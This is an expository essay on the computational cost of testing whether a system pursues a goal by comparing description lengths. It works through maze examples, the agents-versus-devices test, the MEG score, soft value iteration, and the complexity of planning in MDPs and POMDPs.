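# The computational cost of attributing goals by compression in large environments

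## Why testing a goal requires planning

Goal attribution by compression uses only a system's behaviour to decide whether it has a goal. An observer describes the behaviour twice, once as "it pursues this goal, except at these moments" and once without mentioning any goal, and compares the lengths. If the description with the goal is much shorter, the observer has reason to say that the system pursues it. The approach goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that people may ascribe beliefs and goals to a thing when doing so helps them predict it. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) takes up three of Dennett's cases. "It wants to reach the ground" is a poor description of a falling stone because, unlike Newtonian physics, it does not account for the stone's parabolic path. For a thermostat, the descriptions with and without a goal are about equally simple. For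 the third case, a game-playing computer, the paper's example is the policy network of the go program AlphaGo. A mechanical description of the network is mostly a long list of weights, while "it wants to win at the game of go" fits on one line.

Checking the short line takes a lot of computation, though. To compare it with AlphaGo's moves, an observer must work out which moves a player who wanted to win would make, and that requires playing go well. Other goals raise the same difficulty, which a small maze can illustrate.

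### The maze

Suppose a robot is in a maze of 10 by 10 cells, with walls between some of the cells and one exit. The maze is the environment, the robot's current cell is the state, and the actions in every state are up, down, left and right. A policy is the robot's rule for choosing an action. The simplest kind lists one action per cell, while a random policy gives each action a probability. A reward function, or reward for short, scores the states, for instance 1 for the exit and 0 for every other cell. "Reach the exit", "reach the top left corner" and "keep away from the walls" are all rewards in this sense.

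If the next cell depends only on the current cell and the chosen action, perhaps with some chance of slipping, and the robot can see where it is, the maze is a Markov decision process (MDP). If the lights are off and the robot can only feel the walls beside it, the maze is a partially observed MDP (POMDP). Many cells feel alike, so the robot has to act on beliefs, which assign a probability to each cell it might be in. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example of a mouse that doesn't know its own position or the cheese's, and can only smell the direction of the cheese.

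A planner is a procedure that takes an environment and a reward and returns the behaviour expected of an agent pursuing that reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, define it as a function from rewards to policies that contains all of the agent's rationality and bias, so it need not return optimal behaviour. Many researchers use a planner that returns a soft-optimal policy, which favours better actions without always taking the best.

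Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead infers a reward from behaviour. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define the task as finding the reward that best explains the observed behaviour, given an MDP with its reward missing. IRL usually assumes that there is a reward to find. Compression gives a way to test whether the system pursues any goal at all, and to measure how strongly.

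### Counting the bits

The description length of something is the number of bits needed to write it down in a fixed code. Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* starts from the observation that any regularity in data allows a shorter description. A one-line program can print a 10,000-bit string that repeats 0001, but the shortest program that prints the results of 10,000 coin tosses almost certainly has to contain the whole string. The length of the shortest program is the most general measure, but no algorithm can find that program for every string, so in practice people use a more limited code.

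The simplest such code has two parts, a hypothesis and then the data encoded with its help. If the hypothesis assigns probabilities, the second part takes −log₂ P(data given hypothesis) bits. An event with probability 1/2 takes one bit and one with probability 1/4 takes two, so a hypothesis that predicts well leaves little to encode beyond its errors. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) expresses the total as the minimum, over a model's parameters, of the bits for the parameters plus the bits for the data under them. Parameters that take more bits to encode reduce the total only if they save more bits in the data than they add.

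For goals, the reward takes the place of the parameters and the planner supplies the probabilities. This is the goal-based code, and its length is

score = minimum over rewards r of [ L(r) − log₂ P(behaviour given planner(r)) ]

Here L(r) is the length of the reward, and the second term is the length of the corrections needed where the robot departs from the planner's prediction. The compression gain is the number of bits this saves compared with a stated code that includes no goal.

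Suppose the observer has recorded 50 moves, over several runs from different starting cells. A code that guesses uniformly among the four actions uses 2 bits per move, or 100 bits in all. Naming the exit as one of 100 cells takes log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits. Suppose also that the planner gives probability 0.9 to the move on the shortest route and divides the rest equally among the other three, and that the robot takes the shortest route in 45 of the 50 moves. Those 45 moves take 0.15 bits each and the other 5 take 4.9 bits each, so the corrections total 31.4 bits. The whole description is 38 bits long, 62 bits shorter than with the uniform code.

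If the observer tries the wrong corner as the goal and the planner's most likely move matches the robot's only 15 times, the corrections take 174 bits and the total is 181, which is much worse than guessing. A reward of zero everywhere, which Arora and Doshi mention as one of the degenerate rewards that can explain any observations, also fails. It makes a soft-optimal planner assign every move the same probability, so the corrections take the same 100 bits as uniform guessing.

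These figures depend on the code for rewards, since, as Grünwald warns, the same hypothesis can be very long in one code and quite short in another. They also depend on the goal-free code. A robot that always goes right will look goal-directed compared with uniform guessing, the baseline in MacDermott and colleagues' maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) score, but not compared with a code that contains the phrase "always right".

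### The lookup table and the exit

A lookup table is a stronger goal-free description than guessing. It lists the robot's action for every cell, so it can reproduce any deterministic policy exactly. At 2 bits per cell, the table takes 200 bits for the 10 by 10 maze and 20,000 bits for a 100 by 100 maze. Most tables have no pattern that would shorten them.

The description of the goal "reach the exit" hardly grows with the maze. The number of the exit cell takes 6.6 bits in the small maze and 13.3 in the large one. If the code has a rule for recognising exits, the description doesn't grow at all, because the same rule works for a maze of any size. Compression therefore looks so promising in large environments because the difference in length between the table and the goal is greatest there.

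Writing a policy as a reward does not by itself make it shorter. A reward with an unrelated value for each cell grows with the maze, as the table does. Armstrong and Mindermann construct an extreme case, a reward of 1 for whatever action the policy takes and 0 for every other action. This reward can fit any policy and requires no real planning, since choosing the action with the highest immediate reward recovers the policy, but it contains the whole table. A short reward such as "reach the exit" leaves nearly all of the computation to the planner.

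Seven bits can replace 200 because the map of the maze supplies the missing information. Yang and colleagues explain coding through a sender, Alice, and a receiver, Bob, who already has the inputs and needs only the labels. In the maze, Bob has the map and the planner. Alice sends him the exit cell and the corrections, and Bob runs the planner to recover the moves. The message can be short because Bob does the planning. The bit count leaves out his running time, though people disagree about whether it should.

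Alice and Bob also have to agree on the planner beforehand. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that for any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward. One such planner ignores the reward and returns the policy. An observer who could pick a new planner for each case without counting its length could put the lookup table inside it and "confirm" any goal.

### From a reward to predicted actions

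Many hypotheses yield predictions with little computation. For a polynomial fitted to points, one of Grünwald's examples, we can calculate the predicted y from x with some arithmetic. A reward doesn't give predictions this directly. When an agent is twelve moves from the exit, all four actions lead to cells with reward 0. The reward alone gives no reason to expect left rather than right, because the actions differ in what can happen afterwards.

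The planner works this out backwards from the exit. In a maze without slipping it can label the exit 0, the cells one move away 1, the cells two moves away 2, and so on until every cell has a number. The predicted action is the one that leads to a lower number. If the robot can slip, or if several cells carry rewards, the labels become expected values:

Q(s, a) = r(s) + γ × the average of V(s′) over the possible next states s′

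Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s. V(s′) is the value of the best action available in the next state, and γ is a discount slightly below 1 that makes an early reward worth more than a late one. Each cell's value depends on its neighbours' values, so the planner recomputes the values across the grid repeatedly until they barely change.

To compute the score, the observer must also turn the values of actions into probabilities. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) uses a standard rule that makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(beta × value), where beta is a rationality parameter. At beta = 0 every action is equally likely, and at high beta the agent nearly always chooses the best one. The observer needs these probabilities before looking up the probability of each recorded move and adding up the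 bits.

The observer also has to work out the best action in cells far from the goal. A new wall beside the exit can reverse the best action in cells on the far side of the maze, even though the reward is unchanged. Moving the goal by one cell, from one side of a wall to the other, can have the same effect. In general, the observer has to plan for each reward.

Many methods for inferring rewards use the same loop. In the earlier Bayesian methods that Bajgar and colleagues set out to improve, the algorithm proposes a reward, plans for it, scores the behaviour and moves on to the next reward, sometimes thousands of times. In Arora and Doshi's template, which fits many IRL methods, the algorithm solves the MDP for the current reward, compares the result with the observed behaviour, adjusts the reward and repeats. Solving the MDP takes most of the time in each round. Econometricians estimating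 people's preferences from their choices arrived at the same structure independently. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, describes the economist John Rust's 1987 method, which searches over rewards and solves a complete planning problem at every step. Kang considers this statistically the right approach but difficult to carry out.

### What the test costs

To a first approximation, then,

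total cost = number of candidate rewards × cost of planning for one

Looking up the recorded moves afterwards adds very little.

For a small maze, the second factor is modest. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the cost of one planning pass as proportional to H × |S|² × |A|, where H is the number of moves ahead, |S| is the number of states, and |A| is the number of actions. This applies to a setting with a finite number of moves and a table of states. Looking 25 moves ahead on the 10 by 10 grid takes 25 × 10,000 × 4, or a million operations. A processor that does a billion operations a second needs about a millisecond.

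At one millisecond per plan, the observer can test all 100 goals of the form "reach this cell" in 0.1 seconds. But the robot's goal might be to reach any one of several cells. Each cell can be in or out of the goal set, so there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets, about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Testing them all would take about 4 × 10¹⁹ years, roughly three billion times the age of the universe, and a planner a thousand times faster would still need 4 × 10¹⁶ years. The maze is the same and each plan is no harder to compute, so the increase comes entirely from the number of goals to test.

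The formula somewhat overstates the computation required, because successive candidates often resemble each other. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that a planner can start from the policy it found for the previous reward and usually finish in a few steps. This reduces the computation needed for each plan but not the number of candidates.

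The score lets the observer skip some candidates without planning. Corrections can't take fewer than zero bits, so once the observer has found a 38-bit description, no reward longer than 38 bits can beat it. A code that Bob can decode has room for at most 2³⁸ rewards of 38 bits or fewer, but that is still about 270 billion, or nearly nine years of planning. The saving also disappears as the observer records more moves. With 500 moves and the same rate of strays, the best description would be about 320 bits long. A yes or no for each cell describes any set of goal cells in 100 bits, so the observer could no longer skip any set.

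In larger environments, planning for even one reward can become very hard, and then both factors are large. Researchers have responded in four ways. Some keep exact planning but test only a short list of goals, as Orseau and colleagues did with four coloured balloons in a small gridworld. Others learn the reward and the planner together, using a trained model that returns approximate behaviour instead of an exact plan. A third option is to plan once for a whole family of rewards, then obtain the behaviour for any member with little further computation. The fourth is a proposal to count computation as part of the description, so that a goal that takes an enormous amount of planning no longer counts as having a short description.

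## Exact planning for a short list of goals

Most of the computation in the maze came from the number of candidate goals, so the simplest remedy is to test only a few. An observer with four candidate goals can plan for each of them exactly. The score then measures how well the best goal on the list predicts the behaviour, and doesn't depend on how thorough a search was or how closely a trained model imitates a planner.

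Orseau and colleagues built their test this way. Their gridworld has four balloons in fixed positions (red, green, blue and magenta) and a yellow triangle that can move up, down, left or right unless a wall is in the way. They moved the triangle along various paths and calculated whether each path looked more like the work of an agent, which pursues a goal, or of a device, which only reacts to its inputs.

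### Devices and agents

A device in this test responds to its last move and to the kind of cell in front of it: a wall, an empty cell or one of the four balloons. With four moves and six kinds of cell, there are 4 × 6 = 24 possible contexts. A deterministic device is a table with one move for each context, and there are 4²⁴ such tables, or about 3 × 10¹⁴.

Orseau and colleagues combine all of these devices, along with noisy versions of them, into a mixture, which is a weighted average of the probabilities that the individual devices give to the observed moves. They can calculate it without going through the tables one by one. In any context, the mixture gives a move the probability

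(times the system has made this move in this context + 1) / (visits to this context + 4)

On the first visit to a context, every move has probability 1/4. If the system makes the same move on every visit, its probability rises to 2/5, 3/6, 4/7 and so on. A triangle that runs round a block of four empty cells for 25 steps meets four contexts about six times each, and the formula gives its moves a description length of about 18 nats. A nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms and equals 1.44 bits.

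For the agents, there are four rewards, each worth 1 at one balloon and 0 everywhere else. The observer solves an MDP for each reward, with the triangle's row and column as the state, and so learns the best moves from every cell. The agent is ε-greedy: with probability 1 − ε it takes a best move, choosing equally among ties, and with probability ε it takes one of the other moves. Since the observer doesn't know ε, the test averages over all values from 0 to 1. If there are no ties, a path of T moves, of which k are best moves, has the probability

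1 / [ (T + 1) × C(T, k) × 3^(T − k) ]

where C(T, k) is the number of ways to choose k moves out of T. For the maze robot, which took the shortest route in 45 of its 50 moves, this comes to 34.6 bits of corrections. The earlier figure was 31.4 bits, but that calculation took the robot's 90 per cent success rate as known. The extra 3.2 bits are the price of not knowing it.

The agent mixture gives each balloon a weight of 1/4, so naming the goal takes 2 bits. In principle, Orseau and colleagues would include every computable device and reward, giving more weight to those with shorter descriptions. For devices, they could instead use a prior that also penalises computing time. The experiments use the simpler mixtures.

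Bayes' rule then turns the two descriptions into a probability. With equal prior odds,

P(agent) = P(moves given agents) / [ P(moves given agents) + P(moves given devices) ]

The compression gain is the number of nats by which the agent description is shorter than the description under the device mixture, which is the goal-free code. Each nat of gain multiplies the odds in favour of an agent by e, or about 2.7.

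The device and agent sides of this comparison need very different amounts of computation. A device's moves in different contexts are independent, so the average over 3 × 10¹⁴ tables splits into 24 small averages. The agent side has no such shortcut because the best move towards a balloon depends on the routes through the rest of the grid, so each of the four goals needs its own plan. Once the plans exist, scoring takes time proportional to the number of goals times the length of the path, which is about 100 lookups for four goals and 25 moves.

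### Results for six paths

Orseau and colleagues report the description lengths as negative log-likelihoods in nats, so the smaller number is the better description.

| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Circling for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Turning at each wall | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Slow route to the blue balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Towards magenta, then to green (switching allowed) | 64.49 | 30.30 |
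| The same path (switching not allowed) | 64.49 | 92.14 |
| Random moves for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

Guessing uniformly among four moves takes 1.39 nats per step, or 34.7 nats for the 25 steps of circling. The agent description of circling is longer than that, so none of the four balloons helps to predict it. Uniform guessing takes 138.6 nats for the random path, and both mixtures take a few more nats to rule out a pattern.

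The straight path favours an agent by 6.85 nats, or odds of about 940 to 1. The margin is small in nats because a device that mostly keeps going in the same direction also predicts the path fairly well. The slow route favours an agent by 11.49 nats, even though the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon it could have reached in 36. Orseau and colleagues explain that the blue balloon is hard to reach, which makes up for the detours.

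The path with a change of goal shows that omitting a hypothesis can reverse the result. The triangle heads for the magenta balloon, turns away before reaching it and goes to the green one. If the agent model allows only one goal for the whole path, its description takes 92.14 nats, which is 27.7 more than the device description. If the model allows switching, its description is 34.2 nats shorter than the device description. Both balloons were already on the list of goals, but the first model lacked the hypothesis "first magenta, then green".

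Orseau and colleagues added this hypothesis with a switching model, which gives the agent a probability of 1/(t + 1) of changing goals at step t. A change at step 20 adds about 4.4 nats to the code length, whereas allowing changes shortened the code for this path by 61.8 nats. The model covers every possible sequence of the four goals, about 10²⁴ of them for a path of 40 steps, but it needs only the same four plans. It needs more lookups, however, because it doesn't work well with the average over all values of ε. Orseau and colleagues use 50 fixed noise levels instead, which makes scoring take 50 times as long.

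The saving depends on the model's assumption that the agent pursues each balloon as if it would never switch. An agent that intended from the start to visit magenta and then green might choose its first route to suit the second, and the observer would have to plan separately for the reward for visiting both in that order.

### Scoring a single reward

MacDermott and colleagues' MEG score measures how strongly a system pursues one particular reward. It uses soft-optimal behaviour instead of ε-greedy behaviour. An ε-greedy agent makes all wrong moves equally often, while a soft-optimal agent makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones.

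The choice comes from the principle of maximum entropy. For each level of average reward that an agent could achieve, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random policy that achieves it. The prediction then assumes nothing about the agent beyond how well it does. In an MDP, these policies are the soft-optimal ones, one for each value of the rationality parameter beta. The score for a system with policy π and a reward r is

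MEG = maximum over beta of the average, over behaviour under π, of Σ [ ln π_beta(action) − ln(1 / number of actions) ]

where π_beta is the soft-optimal policy for r, each probability is for the action in the state where the system took it, and the sum runs over all of the system's decisions. The length of the reward doesn't appear, since the observer has named the reward in advance. MacDermott and colleagues also define a version for an unknown reward, which takes the highest score over a whole class of rewards.

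Their example is a mouse in the middle of a small grid. The cheese is on the left or the right with equal probability, and the mouse can see which. The reward is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8. A soft-optimal mouse does so with probability

e^beta / (e^beta + e^−beta)

which equals 0.8 when beta = ln 2, or about 0.69. The average log-probability of the mouse's moves under this prediction is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Uniform guessing gives ln(1/2) = −0.69, so MEG is 0.19 nats. For a mouse that always goes to the cheese, the best prediction has infinite beta and makes no errors, so MEG is 0.69 nats, or one bit.

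A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, with beta at minus infinity, because the reward predicts its behaviour just as well. MacDermott and colleagues suggest giving such scores a minus sign if a user wants to distinguish the two cases.

Fitting beta also makes the units of the reward irrelevant. If beta were always 1, the prediction for a mouse that always gets the cheese would be 0.88, and doubling the reward would raise it to 0.98. The same mouse would seem more goal-directed only because the reward was written in different units. With a fitted beta, doubling the reward halves beta and leaves the score unchanged.

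The highest possible score grows with the number of decisions. With four actions, it is ln 4 per move, or 69.3 nats for the 50 moves in the maze. This equals the 100 bits of the uniform code, so a system with the maximum score needs no corrections.

### Soft value iteration

The mouse makes only one decision. For a longer path, the planner must work out what a soft-optimal agent would do later, including its later mistakes. The method for this is soft value iteration, which Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive step by step. It resembles ordinary planning, but it replaces the value of the best next action with a soft maximum over all of the next actions:

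Q(s, a) = r(s) + the average over next states s′ of (1/beta) × ln Σ exp(beta × Q(s′, a′))

The sum is over the actions a′ available in s′. As before, the agent takes each action with probability proportional to exp(beta × Q). When the number of moves is finite, the planner starts from the last move and works backwards, so it doesn't have to go through each path separately. For 25 moves, there would be 4²⁵, or about 10¹⁵, paths.

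The soft maximum is higher when an agent has several good options, and this bonus shrinks as beta rises. Suppose a robot must enter one of two rooms and then make one more move. In the left room, one of the four moves earns 1 and the others earn 0. In the right room, every move earns 0.9. An ordinary planner prefers the left room. In soft value iteration with beta = 5, the left room is worth 1.00 and the right room 1.18, so the robot goes right with probability 0.70. With beta = 20, the right room's value falls to 0.97, and the robot goes left with probability 0.65.

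So changing beta can reverse which move is most likely, even when the reward and the rooms stay the same. An observer therefore has to plan again for each value of beta. For the ε-greedy agent, it can plan once and adjust the noise afterwards, because the best moves don't depend on ε.

The algorithm for a known reward therefore repeats four steps:

1. Run soft value iteration with the current beta.
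2. Calculate the average reward that the resulting policy would earn.
3. Subtract this from the average reward that the real system earns.
4. Change beta in proportion to the difference, and start again.

The mouse that gets the cheese 80 per cent of the time earns 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average. With a starting value of beta = 0 and a step size of 1, the successive estimates of beta are 0.60, 0.66 and 0.68, approaching 0.69. Predictive accuracy is a concave function of beta, so the fit can't get stuck at a local maximum below the global one. If the system is optimal, beta grows without limit, but the score still approaches the right value.

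Each repetition includes a full planning pass, as in IRL. If a fit takes 100 passes at a millisecond each, one reward in the small maze takes a tenth of a second, and the 100 rewards of the form "reach this cell" take ten seconds. That is still feasible, but the total time is now the number of rewards times the number of passes per reward times the time per pass.

### What a short list secures

With exact planning, two observers who use the same list of goals, planner and goal-free code will get the same score. MacDermott and colleagues point out that MEG is deterministic for a known reward, but their search over unknown rewards depends on the random starting values of a neural network.

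A short list also keeps the test from becoming trivial. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) proves that every deterministic behaviour is the uniquely best behaviour for some combination of goal and environment, because one can always imagine an environment in which any departure from that behaviour makes success impossible. The paper presents this as a challenge for tests like that of Orseau and colleagues. If an observer listed all such combinations without penalising any of them, every deterministic system would appear to have a goal. This cannot happen when the list contains only four balloons. Penalising each goal by its length would also prevent it, but the observer would then need a code for goals.

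McGregor, who also worked on *Agents and Devices*, and two co-authors raise a deeper objection in *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025). They regard the goal-based and mechanical descriptions as explanations of the same system that needn't compete, and they doubt that agents and non-agents can be told apart in principle. This counts against reading P(agent) as the probability that a system belongs to one of two natural classes. It matters less for the compression gain, which only measures which of two codes is shorter and by how much.

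The short list is easiest to defend when the experimenters have set the goal themselves, because they then know the right goal is on it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) compares the moves of language models on grids with the optimal policy for a known goal. The models' moves agreed with that policy less often on larger grids and on grids with more obstacles. Agreement also fell steadily with distance from the goal, up to about 20 steps. But the comparison measures planning skill as well as goal-directedness, since a model that pursues the goal but plans badly will score lower than one that plans well.

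Even with the right reward and exact planning, the score depends on what kind of errors the agent is assumed to make. MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 cells with a reward of +10 at the goal, −10 on the cliff and −1 elsewhere. The optimal policy for a single goal square scored 37.8. An ε-greedy policy with ε = 0.1 scored only 2.4 for the environment's reward, although a search over other rewards found a score of 26.1. The 2.4 is probably so low because random moves lead onto the cliff as readily as anywhere else, while a soft-optimal agent with a high beta hardly ever goes there. Fitting these moves requires a lower beta, which makes all the predictions less certain.

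### Goals that are not on the list

Orseau and colleagues remark that one might be tempted to say that the triangle on the wall-following path wants to avoid walls, but that it seems less like an agent once there is a simple rule for when to turn. The balloon experiments did not test this goal, because their list contains only balloons. The figure of 45.55 nats shows that no balloon explains the path, but not how well "avoid the walls" would explain it. That goal would need a description shorter than 20.09 nats to beat the device.

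Researchers in goal recognition, who try to identify an agent's goal while it is still acting, usually rely on a fixed list too. In *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026), the observer computes two optimal plans for every goal, one of which must include the observed actions. *Temporally Extended Goal Recognition in Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Domain Models* (2023) needs only one planner call per goal. In both, computation grows linearly with the number of goals. The same is true of *GRAIL* (2026), which trains a policy for each goal and describes a closed, known set of goals as the standard formulation in much of the field. *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation* (2026) explicitly assumes that exactly one goal in the set is correct.

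Anschel and Keren (2026), in *WoRD*, tested what happens when the true goal is missing from the list. In a simulated world with two possible destinations, they removed the true one and gave each method the other destination and two irrelevant ones. One method, which tracks each candidate with a separate filter, ended all 200 trials with full confidence in a wrong goal. It had to divide a total probability of 1 among the remaining candidates, however badly they fitted. Anschel and Keren's method gave its top candidate a probability of at least 0.9 in only 3 per cent of trials, but its average confidence was still 0.80.

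The agent-or-device test has a safeguard that these methods lack, since the device mixture can win when no goal fits. But when it wins, an observer can't tell whether the system has no goal or has one that is missing from the list. The path from magenta to green would have counted as a device's because its goal was missing from the list.

A longer list of goals still leaves open how finely to describe each one. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) ask whether a mouse wants this piece of cheese or any cheese, and whether it wants to eat it now or later. They argue that measures of goal-directedness assume that someone can specify and enumerate the goals, and that a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system. Orseau and colleagues would accept much of the last point, because they call their probability subjective and dependent on the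 observer's knowledge. The question about detail is harder to answer, because "reach the exit" and "reach the exit before dark" may predict the same 50 moves, and exact planning then gives both the same corrections. Ten independent qualifications of this kind, each either included or left out, would turn one goal into 1,024.

The observer also needs an accurate environment to plan in. MacDermott and colleagues say that recordings of behaviour aren't enough to compute MEG, because the algorithm must be able to try out other policies. They warn that the computation may be intractable in high-dimensional settings. The experiments on exact scoring have used much smaller environments. CliffWorld has 40 cells, and Xu and Rivera (2024) note in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* that Orseau and colleagues tested their method only in small gridworlds.

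## How the cost grows with the environment

CliffWorld's 40 cells fit in a small table, and exact planning for one reward takes almost no time. Each plan takes longer to compute in a larger environment. If the agent sees only part of that environment, it acts on beliefs that the observer also has to infer. A larger environment also contains more things an agent could want, so the observer has more rewards to test. A faster planner reduces the time per plan, but the observer still has to infer the agent's beliefs and test just as many rewards.

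### Planning for one reward

Each sweep of value iteration, the method used for the maze, takes about S² × A operations for S states and A actions. That is 40,000 operations for the 10 by 10 maze and 400 million for a 100 by 100 maze. In practice, a move can end in only a few neighbouring cells. If there are at most three, the planner can skip the rest, and a sweep of the larger maze takes 120,000 operations. Each sweep carries the exit's value one cell further, so mazes with longer routes need more sweeps.

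MDP planning takes polynomial time, meaning at most some fixed power of the size of the full table. Problems with this property form the class P. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that MDP planning is complete for P, so any other problem in P can be rewritten as an MDP with little computation. A very fast parallel algorithm for MDPs would therefore give one for every problem in P, which most researchers think is impossible. However, the same paper shows that parallel machines can solve deterministic MDPs, such as mazes without slipping, very fast.

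These estimates measure computation by the number of states, which can grow much faster than the environment's description. Suppose the 10 by 10 maze also has pressure plates, each of which opens or shuts one door when the robot steps on it. The state now includes whether each door is open or shut, so each new door doubles the number of states. A door adds only 14 bits to the map, with 6.6 to identify the plate's cell and 7.5 to identify which of the 180 boundaries between cells has the door. The times below assume four operations per state and a billion operations a second.

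| Doors | Added length of the map | States | Time for one sweep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 bits | 100 | 0.4 microseconds |
| 10 | 141 bits | 102,400 | 0.4 milliseconds |
| 20 | 283 bits | 10⁸ | 0.4 seconds |
| 40 | 565 bits | 10¹⁴ | 5 days |
| 60 | 848 bits | 10²⁰ | 15,000 years |

A cleverer planner could do better in many such mazes. If forty of the doors are in a corner that no route to the exit passes through, it can ignore them. But no planner can do better in every case. *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems* (Mundhenk, Goldsmith and colleagues, 2000) notes that when an MDP has a very compact description, the optimal policy is provably not computable in time polynomial in the description's length. Unlike many hardness results, this one doesn't depend on the unproved assumption that P differs from NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check.

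The observer could avoid the table by looking ahead only from the states that the robot visited. The amount of computation then depends on the distance to the goal instead of the number of states. With four possible moves at each step, there are about 17 million paths of 12 moves and about 10¹⁸ paths of 30 moves. Looking ahead therefore works when the goal is near, or when the observer can discard most paths early.

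### The new algorithm for linear programming

In November 2026 OpenAI settled an old question about linear programming, the problem of minimising a weighted sum of variables subject to linear constraints. The result bears on MDPs because planning in them is a linear program:

minimise the sum of V(s) over all states, subject to V(s) ≥ r(s) + γ × the average of V(s′), for every state s and action a

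The smallest values that satisfy these constraints are the values of the optimal policy. For the plain 10 by 10 maze, the program has 100 variables and 400 constraints.

Sophie Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that researchers had known how to solve linear programs in weakly polynomial time since Khachiyan's work on the ellipsoid method, but had no strongly polynomial algorithm. The weakly polynomial bound on running time includes the number of bits in the data, so a program with longer numbers may need more arithmetic operations, and each operation also takes longer. OpenAI's algorithm is strongly polynomial, so the number of operations depends only on the number of variables and constraints.

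For MDPs, the new algorithm's bound on the number of operations does not depend on the exact rewards, the slipping probabilities or the discount the observer chooses. In value iteration, each sweep multiplies the remaining error by at most γ, so cutting the error to a thousandth takes up to 688 sweeps at γ = 0.99 and up to 6.9 million at γ = 0.999999. In 2011, Yinyu Ye proved that two standard methods, the simplex method and policy iteration, are strongly polynomial for MDPs with a fixed discount, but his bound grows as the discount approaches 1.

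The number of states still matters because the linear program has one variable for each state. With 60 doors it has 10²⁰ variables, too many for an observer to write down. Any method that returns a value for every state takes at least S steps. The result also applies only to planners that look for the best actions, as the ε-greedy test does. It does not cover soft-optimal planning, because the soft maximum in soft value iteration is not linear.

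The same is true of a result for games. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False* (Kalai, 2026) lists among the month's advances a polynomial-time algorithm for optimal play in zero-sum stochastic games with perfect information, in which two opponents see everything and may face chance events. An observer can now compute how a player who wants to win such a game would play, in time polynomial in the number of positions. But the number of positions can be very large. A go board allows up to 10¹⁷² arrangements, because each of its 361 points can be empty, black or white.

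### Acting without seeing the state

When the lights are off, the robot's best move depends on its belief about where it is, and this belief depends on everything it has done and felt so far. A cell can have a wall on any of its four sides, so there are 16 possible signals. With four possible moves, that makes 64 combinations of move and signal at each step. If the robot's sense of touch sometimes fails, so that any signal can occur in any cell, there are 64¹⁰, or about 10¹⁸, possible histories after ten steps, even though the maze has only 100 cells.

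A good planner can save work when some histories lead to the same belief, but the worst case is still much harder than for an MDP. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that planning in a POMDP with a finite number of moves is complete for PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. PSPACE contains NP, so they consider a polynomial-time algorithm even less likely for this problem than for the NP-complete problems, which are the hardest in NP.

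If the agent can act forever, no algorithm can solve every case. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 1999 that it is undecidable whether some policy reaches the goal with more than a given probability, and whether some policy in a POMDP earns more than a given total reward. Discounting future rewards leaves the problem undecidable but allows approximation. If γ is 0.99 and no single reward exceeds 1, the rewards after the first 917 moves add less than 0.01 to the total. The observer can stop planning there, but planning 917 moves ahead is still PSPACE-hard.

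One way to make the problem easier is to assume that the agent is simple. A robot with little memory is often a more believable hypothesis than one that remembers everything. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* (2000) restricts the agent in a POMDP to policies with short descriptions. Finding the best small policy is NP^PP-complete, whereas finding the best policy of any size is PSPACE-complete. PP contains problems such as deciding whether more than half of the possible random outcomes are successes, and calculating how much reward a given small policy earns is complete for this class. NP^PP adds a search over policies, each of which is checked by solving a PP problem. Even with this restriction, the observer has no efficient method that works in general.

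### Pairs of reward and belief

An observer knows what the robot knows in a lit maze but has to guess in a dark one, so each candidate goal must then combine a reward with a belief. Different combinations can predict exactly the same behaviour.

Suppose a mouse is in the middle of a dark corridor, with cheese at one end and nothing at the other. It goes left. If p is the probability that the mouse gives to the cheese being on the left, and the empty end is worth 0, then

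value of left − value of right = (2p − 1) × reward for cheese

Three pairs give the same answer:

| Reward for cheese | Belief that it is on the left | Value of left | Value of right |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| −1 | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| +3 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 1.2 |

One mouse wants the cheese and thinks it is probably on the left. Another wants to avoid the cheese and thinks it is probably on the right. A third wants the cheese more strongly than the first but is less sure where it is. For each mouse, the expected value of going left is 0.6 higher than that of going right, so a soft-optimal planner makes the same prediction for all three at every beta. At beta = 2, for example, each mouse goes left with probability 0.77. Watching one mouse make this choice a thousand times would show that it prefers left, but not which of the three combinations of desire and belief it has.

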